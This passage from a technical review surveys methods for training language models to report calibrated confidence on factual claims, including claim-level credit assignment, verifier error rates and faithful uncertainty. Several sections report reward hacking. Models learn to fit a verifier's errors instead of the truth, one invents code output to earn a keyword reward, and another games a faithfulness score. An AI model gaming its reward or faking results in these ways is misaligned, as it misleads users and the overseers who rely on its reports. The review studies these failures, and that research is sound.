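In the ordinary comparison, the model is penalized slightly for writing 0.6 beside a wrong answer, although the only other wrong answer came with 0.9. The second comparison corrects that. The total for each number is the same either way, +0.15 for 0.6 and −0.15 for 0.9, so the method removes noise without changing the average training signal. To check the estimates, Pavlenko and colleagues sampled 32 confidence statements for each fixed solution to 100 problems and calculated what the advantage should have been. Their comparison came closest, with smaller errors than the group average. It gives no training signal for a wrong answer that is alone in its group, since that answer would be compared only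 with itself.

### Giving each claim its own credit

Separating answers from confidence still leaves true and false claims in the same block. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys refinements of GRPO, many of which divide a response into segments and estimate how much each contributed to the final result. Long factual answers make this easier in one respect, because the verifier already labels every claim, but each label still has to be linked to the corresponding words in the answer.

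Xie and colleagues build that link in FARCA. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into facts and returns the position of the words that state each one. A verifier compares the fact with Wikipedia text and gives it a score r between −1 (no support) and 1 (full support). If the whole rollout has advantage A, the words that state the fact receive:

(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much to trust the verdict. Words that belong to several facts get the average, and words that belong to none keep A.

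In the first Oldquist group, the unsupported claim D shared its rollout's advantage of +0.33. With w = 0.8 and r = −1, its words would correctly get a negative value, −0.20. The supported claim A shared its rollout's advantage of −1.67. With r = 1, its words would correctly get a positive value, +1.00.

FARCA sets w by removing the evidence sentences most similar to the fact and running the verifier again. A large change in the score suggests that the verdict depended on that evidence. In a pilot with three verifiers, verdicts whose scores changed more agreed more often with human labels. A fact whose change equals the median on a calibration set gets a weight of 0.5. A fully unsupported fact in a good rollout gets a negative signal only when w is above 0.5.

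This rule may correct false claims less than Xie and colleagues intend. If no evidence supports a claim, the verifier will probably give it a low score both before and after the evidence is removed. Because the score changes little, the claim gets a low weight and keeps most of the credit it shares with neighbouring claims. Supported claims get the strongest correction because their scores drop sharply without their evidence. Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models this way and report better factuality with no loss of general reasoning. Their tests use mostly short answers, and FARCA doesn't train stated confidence.

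*SD-GRPO* (2026) instead scores each segment of a long answer about images separately and compares it with the corresponding segment in the other rollouts. On questions about several charts at once, this improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. The comparison requires matching segments across rollouts. This is easy for an answer about three charts, which has three obvious parts, but harder for biographies, since two biographies of Oldquist may share only half their claims.

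The same idea could apply to confidence. In the two-rollout example, comparing only the confidences beside claim D would have favoured the honest rollout, because the penalty is 0.36 for a confidence of 0.60 and 1.00 for a confidence of 1.00. For claims that appear in only one rollout, the designer could use Pavlenko and colleagues' rule and compare each confidence with those beside other claims that got the same verdict. They tested the rule only with one confidence per answer. The comparison would be rougher for claims, because a false claim about a famous person and one about an obscure person warrant different levels of doubt.

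### When only the final outcome has a label

All these methods need a verdict on each claim. Wu and colleagues had verdicts only on final answers, so they scored either the product or the minimum of the model's confidences in a solution's steps. The minimum worked better for single steps, but the product worked better for whole solutions, with an AUROC of 0.883 compared with 0.863.

Neither version of the reward identifies the faulty step. Under the minimum, the reward for a wrong solution depends only on the lowest confidence number, whether that number is attached to the faulty step or a sound one. Any skill at finding the faulty step therefore has to come from what the model can already recognize. The AUROC for single steps can't show how much of this skill the model has. Wrong solutions contain more faulty steps, so a model that merely lowered its confidence throughout them would also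 score well. The judge, GPT-5, was also given the correct final answer, which could have made it more likely to mark steps as faulty in solutions with wrong final answers.

PPO's critic, a second network that after every token predicts the final reward, could also provide confidence for single steps. For whole answers to the hardest problems, its prediction at the last token had a smoothed calibration error of 0.061, compared with 0.177 for the confidence that the Brier-trained model stated.

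The critic failed on single steps because it estimates whether the solution will end correctly given the text so far, not whether the current step is correct. Wu and colleagues found that the critic's estimate fell when the model identified a contradiction, resorted to guessing, or used up its text allowance without much progress, rather than at the earlier step where the error had entered. Likewise, the estimate rose when the model confirmed a result, not at the steps that had produced it.

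## What the trained confidence tracks: the verifier, the truth or the model's belief

The PPO critic's estimate tracked the final grade because the critic was trained on that grade. Stated confidence can likewise track the training signal instead of the truth or the model's belief. Suppose 18 of 20 answers sampled from a model say that Oldquist studied at Uppsala, and that among claims with this much evidence behind them, 75% are true and the verifier approves 70%. The model should write 0.90 if it is reporting its own belief and 0.75 if it is calibrated to the truth. But under a proper scoring rule, writing 0.70 gives the highest expected reward, because the outcome z in training is the verifier's label.

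### How verifier errors shift the best report

Let p be the chance that a claim is true, a the share of false claims that the verifier passes, and b the share of true claims that it rejects. The verifier then approves the claim with probability:

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Under a proper score, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability that the verifier will mark the claim true. If the claim has a 0.95 chance of being true and both of the verifier's error rates are 0.1, that probability is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Training therefore pushes a correct stated confidence of 0.95 down by nine points.

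The table applies the formula to Oldquist's biography. The last column uses error rates from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which tested two commercial checkers. Each passed about 33% of unsupported claims and rejected about 11% of supported ones.

| Claim | Chance of being true | Best report, both rates 10% | Best report, 33% passed and 11% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (botanist) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
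| B (Norway) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| C (Uppsala) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| D (Kamchatka) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| E (1911) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| F (Riga) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Verifier errors narrow the range of the best report. With the error rates in the last column, it runs only from 0.33 to 0.89, and the report for the death in Riga is four times the true chance. The order of the claims stays the same, so the confidence separates true claims from false ones as well as before. Someone who knew both error rates could recover the true chance by subtracting a from the report and dividing the result by 1 − a − b.

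The same verifier errors shift the threshold for including a claim when the reward subtracts a fixed penalty per claim. With a penalty of 0.6, which worked best for CURE, a claim would be worth stating if its chance of being true were at least 0.48. With a penalty of 0.9, no claim would be worth stating, because the verifier approves even claims that are certain to be true only 89% of the time.

Errors also weaken the training signal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that when GRPO subtracts the group average, the constant part of the error drops out and the remaining signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b. For the two commercial checkers, that factor is 0.56.

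### How often claim verifiers are wrong

Verifiers' published error rates vary too widely for a single correction to work for all of them. At the low end, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared its verifier with two human annotators on 1,000 claims and found a false-positive rate of 4.1% and a false-negative rate of 5.7%.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *EAVer*. They ran several verifiers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels for 6,954 claims. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE passed 65.6% of the unsupported claims, VeriScore 50.3% and FActScore 47.4%. Their own verifier, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to search and judge, passed 35.9%, and the same model without training or search passed 89.7%. These figures cover only claims whose wording a program could match to the annotators' list. For the older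 verifiers, many claims had no match, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general tendency to approve unsupported claims.

Hobbs and Hinson's test is easier in one respect, because every claim comes with a document to check it against. On the 29,320 claims of LLM-AggreFact, the best systems average about 79.5% accuracy when true and false claims are weighted equally. Hobbs and Hinson's own system combines three models. They work for the company that makes it, but they froze it before the test and ran each claim once. It scored 91% on one of the eleven datasets and 60% on another. A verifier's error rates therefore depend on the kind of text, and a correction estimated on biographies may be wrong for medicine.

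In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that a verifier had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. They found five wrong, which corresponds to an estimated 3.2% of all accepted claims. This low figure does not measure the share of false claims that the verifier accepts. If 92% of the claims it checked were true, a verifier that accepted a third of the false ones would produce almost the same figure.

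Two verifiers can also disagree about the overall share of unsupported claims. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, marked 28.8% as unsupported, while a language model acting as judge marked 11.0%. A model trained on such claims would need an average confidence of 0.71 to match MiniCheck's labels and 0.89 to match the judge's.

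Human labels are imperfect too. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judging claims from AI-written news agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. A later review covered over 200 claims that the experts had called true and an AI judge had called false. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was open to dispute. One such claim said "all restrictions" on a missile program had expired when some remained. Some of the error that studies attribute to verifiers therefore comes from the annotators.

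*LLMpedia* (2026) found that experts agreed with its judge on 88% to 94% of the claims the judge had called supported or insufficiently documented. The disagreements mostly cancelled out in the totals, so the labels are good enough for estimating a model's accuracy. But a claim-level reward uses each label separately, so each wrong label still misdirects the update for its claim. The experts also saw only the evidence the judge had seen, so the comparison could not catch a failed search.

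### Errors that follow a pattern

The formula for the best report assumes that a and b are the same for every claim. *Checking the Checkers* calls such errors random, meaning that they depend only on whether the response is correct. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

The cardiology errors look systematic. All five were slight distortions of real guidance, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. If a verifier passes 80% of wrong dates, because they are usually close to the right one, but only 10% of wrong places, and rejects 10% of true claims of both kinds, then the model would be rewarded for reporting 0.86 for a date and 0.58 for a place that each have a 0.60 chance of being true. Unlike random errors, this pattern changes how claims rank by confidence, so readers would trust dates too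 much and no single formula could correct the reported values. Calibration figures computed with the same verifier would still look perfect.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how systematic verifier errors affect training (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*). They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and deliberately added errors to the verifier.

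| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random flips of the verdict, at moderate rates | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

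If the verifier wrongly rejects a format, the model can learn to avoid it and then train normally. Wrongly approved answers are harder to unlearn because they earn reward. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so the model had little left to learn from. Rewarding the keywords "Certainly" and "python" had different effects. A model that opened with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, whereas a model rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code and made up its output. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse even when the verifier passed very few wrong answers at first.

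*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, and it studies the false positives already present in a deployed set of programming tests. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with claims and stated confidence. The near-miss case is the most relevant to biographies and medicine, since a wrong year or dose usually resembles the right one. Rewarding correctness as well as accurate confidence gives the model a strong incentive to produce false claims that the verifier accepts. A reward for accurate confidence alone, like LoVeC's, gives it little incentive to do so, because a false sentence marked 0 scores as high as a true one marked with full confidence.

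### Trusting some labels more than others

Designers can try to give unreliable labels less weight. FARCA, published in August 2026, does this for verdicts that barely change when the main evidence is removed. The weighting helped modestly in training. When Xie and colleagues gave every verdict full weight, their Qwen model's average score on four hallucination tests fell from 25.4 to 24.4. Applying each verdict to the whole sentence, instead of only the words that state the fact, lowered the score by about as much.

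Applying the same weights to a confidence reward could introduce a new bias, because supported claims tend to get higher weights than unsupported ones. Suppose the weights average 0.7 for approved claims and 0.3 for rejected ones. For a claim with a 0.6 chance of approval, the report that maximizes the weighted Brier score is:

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78

The model would learn to overstate its confidence by 18 points. The score stays proper only if the weight doesn't depend on the verdict. A designer could achieve this by rescaling the weights so that approved and rejected claims of each kind have the same average weight.

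A second verifier can also help catch labelling errors. In the cardiology study, 27.3% of accepted claims that a second judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen ones. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two models agreed with high confidence that a claim was supported in 20% of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those. Leaving disputed claims out of the reward would make the labels cleaner, but the model would then get no training on the claims where doubt is most useful. Sending them to a better verifier or a person avoids this problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does something similar for mathematics. A small language model rechecks answers that a simple program rejected, and the results are used to estimate b and correct the reward.

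### What a low calibration error leaves out

Even when trained with a perfect verifier, a calibrated model can be useless for finding errors. The model that wrote 0.62 beside every claim about Oldquist is an example. Splitting the Brier score into parts shows that it lacks resolution, meaning its confidence doesn't separate true claims from false ones.

Group the claims by stated confidence. In a group with confidence c, of which a share o is true, the average Brier score is (c − o)² + o(1 − o). Let m be the share of true claims overall. Averaging over all groups, with each weighted by its number of claims, gives:

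Brier score = average of (c − o)² − average of (o − m)² + m(1 − m)

The calibration term, (c − o)², measures how far the stated confidence is from the observed accuracy. The resolution term, (o − m)², measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and it lowers the score because these differences let a reader tell strong claims from weak ones. The base-rate term, m(1 − m), depends only on the fraction of claims that are true and equals the score of a model that writes m beside every claim.

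| Confidence stated for Oldquist's six claims | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| The true chances | 0 | 0.091 | 0.235 | 0.144 |
| The best reports for the commercial checkers | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.235 | 0.165 |

The last row confirms that random verifier errors harm calibration and leave resolution intact.

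The base-rate term improves the Brier score of models whose claims are mostly true, since it falls from 0.25 when half the claims are true to 0.09 when 90% are. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every claim a confidence of 0.95 has a calibration error of only 0.05 and a Brier score of about 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and has a resolution of 0.10 gets a worse score, 0.15. Yet only the second model's confidence helps a reader decide what to check, because the first model's is the same for every claim.

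Training can therefore improve calibration figures without changing how the model judges its claims. Suppose a model states all six claims about Oldquist with certainty, for an expected calibration error of 0.38. If it pads the answer with 20 true botany claims, also stated with certainty, the error falls to 0.09. Padding can also inflate AUROC. If the model assigns a confidence of 1.00 to each botany claim and 0.90 to each Oldquist claim, AUROC is about 0.92 for the whole answer, because most of the true claims are about botany and all the false ones are about Oldquist, but it is still 0.5 for the Oldquist claims alone.

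Wu and colleagues' step-by-step results on BeyondAIME show the effect in real models. The last column gives the Brier score each model would get if it wrote its own accuracy beside every step.

| Model | Steps correct | AUROC | Brier score | Score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 0.601 | 0.211 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.419 | 0.247 |
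| Qwen3-4B, trained on the minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.251 | 0.249 |

Gemini has by far the best Brier score, but a constant confidence value would have scored slightly better. Training brought Qwen3-4B from far behind the constant to about level with it. With an AUROC of 0.788, it could separate good steps from bad ones, so the remaining problem is that its confidence values were too high or too low, which adjusting them afterward could partly fix. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly varied with stated confidence in the frontier models but rose steadily with it in the trained ones.

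### Honesty and the model's own uncertainty

A person who repeats a false rumour they sincerely believe is honest but mistaken. Similarly, a model is honest when its stated confidence matches its own uncertainty, whatever the facts are. *MetaFaith* (2025) calls this faithful calibration. It conflicts with factual calibration whenever the model's beliefs are miscalibrated. In the Uppsala example, the model would have to state 0.90 to be honest and 0.75 to match how often such claims are true, and no single number can do both until its belief falls to 0.75.

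Calibration training could produce the 0.75 in two ways. The model might have learned that it tends to be overconfident about obscure scientists, which is a kind of self-knowledge. Or it might have learned which topics the verifier tends to reject, regardless of what it believes. The number is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an independent measure of the model's uncertainty.

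The usual measure of a model's belief is agreement across samples. It requires no verifier or access to the model's weights, and on LongFact it separated true claims from false ones better than the model's own ratings did. But it depends on the sampling settings, since a model that always picks its most likely next word gives the same answer every time. Training for correctness may also make the answers more uniform without adding knowledge. In long answers, it is also unclear why a claim is missing. If 12 of 20 biographies don't mention where Oldquist studied, the model may doubt that it was Uppsala or may have written about something else. And if training has taught a model to repeat a falsehood that it has reason to doubt, the falsehood will appear in every sample and be counted as a firm belief.

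*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. It trains a model to report an uncertainty computed beforehand from the model's own entropy, a measure of how widely its probabilities spread over alternatives. The trained model can then estimate its uncertainty with little compute, but the training target is still a statistic of the model's outputs.

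Internal probes could catch cases that sampling misses. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and predicts whether a claim is true. If the probe gives 0.3 where the model writes 0.9, the activations contained a reason for doubt that the text left out. However, researchers train probes on correctness labels, so a probe measures what the activations reveal about the truth, or about the verifier's verdict. The activations can contain information that doesn't affect what the model writes. A gap between the probe's prediction and the stated confidence is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove dishonesty.

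Such readouts may also fail on new subjects. The PPO critic is a separate network, but like a probe, it predicts success from the text so far. After training on mathematics, it separated right from wrong answers on SimpleQA slightly better than the stated confidence did (AUROC 0.734 versus 0.704), but its smoothed calibration error was much worse (0.665 versus 0.459).

### Training a model to report its own uncertainty

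*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLMF, a method in which the model writes a confidence score after each sentence. The main reward is highest when that score matches the sentence's consistency with other sampled answers. Further terms reward correct answers, factual calibration and the right format. The training algorithm is GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

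RLMF adds a test of self-knowledge. After each answer, the model predicts what share of its confidence numbers will match the agreement among samples. The method compares this prediction with the actual share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer is more faithful than its group's average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If three of four numbers match, a prediction of 0.75 gives Z = 1, which doubles that part, while a prediction of 0.25 gives Z = 0.75, which multiplies it by 1.75. The difference is small, but it consistently favours answers whose quality the model judged accurately.

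Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. They chose the 1,000 questions with the model's highest ratings of its own faithfulness and the 1,000 with the lowest. The table gives averages over ten tests, including mathematics and science. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The Brier score here compares correctness with the agreement among samples, not with the model's stated confidence.

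| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama, same rewards without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama, RLMF | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, same rewards without the self-prediction | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, RLMF | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 with a MetaFaith prompt | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
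| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a MetaFaith prompt | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.15 |

Both small models became more faithful than the frontier models while answering fewer questions correctly, so this kind of honesty doesn't require much knowledge. Self-prediction added seven points for Llama. It made a large difference for Qwen, but mainly because ordinary training had not improved Qwen at all.

Llama also shows how honesty and accuracy can conflict. With RLMF, its faithfulness rose from 0.77 to 0.84, but its Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.26. Always stating a confidence of 0.41, its accuracy, would have scored better, at about 0.24. The trained Llama therefore reports its uncertainty fairly faithfully, but that uncertainty is a poor guide to the truth. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and say the application should determine which to prioritize.

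A more basic difficulty is that the model controls both sides of the comparison. It can become more faithful by changing its numbers to fit its answers, or by changing its answers so that their consistency is easier to predict. A model that always gave the same answer and gave it a confidence of 1.00 would be perfectly faithful. The rewards for correctness and factual calibration are meant to prevent this, and accuracy held up in the main runs. But in one variation, where Qwen was trained on randomly chosen questions, faithfulness rose to 0.76 while accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.23. The results don't explain why.

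The evaluation has a related weakness, since Liu and colleagues use agreement among samples both as the training target and as the test. A high score shows that the model can predict its own consistency. Probing the trained models would show whether their confidence also matches other signs of uncertainty.

For readers who prefer words to numbers, a second language model rewrites the sentences to express their confidence scores as hedges. Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, and human judges preferred these hedges to those of an earlier fine-tuning method in about 96% of comparisons.

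### Whether the skill carries over to new subjects

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics alone, with programs checking the answers, and then tested it on SimpleQA. The test is informative because if the model had merely memorized which kinds of problems a verifier tends to reject, its confidence should be useless in another field.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed calibration error | Brier score |
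|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on mathematics | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.341 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.436 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.664 | 0.307 | 0.327 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 | 0.178 |

The rise in AUROC suggests that training taught the model to use some signal that mathematics and trivia share. The signal could be the model's own uncertainty, or something simpler, such as how obscure the question sounds.

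Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. Their results support this for discrimination but hardly for calibration. The model got 6% of answers correct, so a calibration error of 0.459 means its average confidence was around 0.5. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.06 would have given a Brier score of 0.055 instead of 0.341. With a confidence cut-off of 0.5, the model would still answer 40% to 46% of all questions wrongly. Wu and colleagues also describe its calibration error as comparable with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which is fair for Gemini but generous for Grok.

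LoVeC's confidence transferred better to descriptions of unfamiliar entities from PopQA, though this task closely resembled the one it had trained on. Zhang and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.062 and a rank correlation of 0.63 for the GRPO version of Llama, compared with 0.237 and 0.05 for prompting alone.
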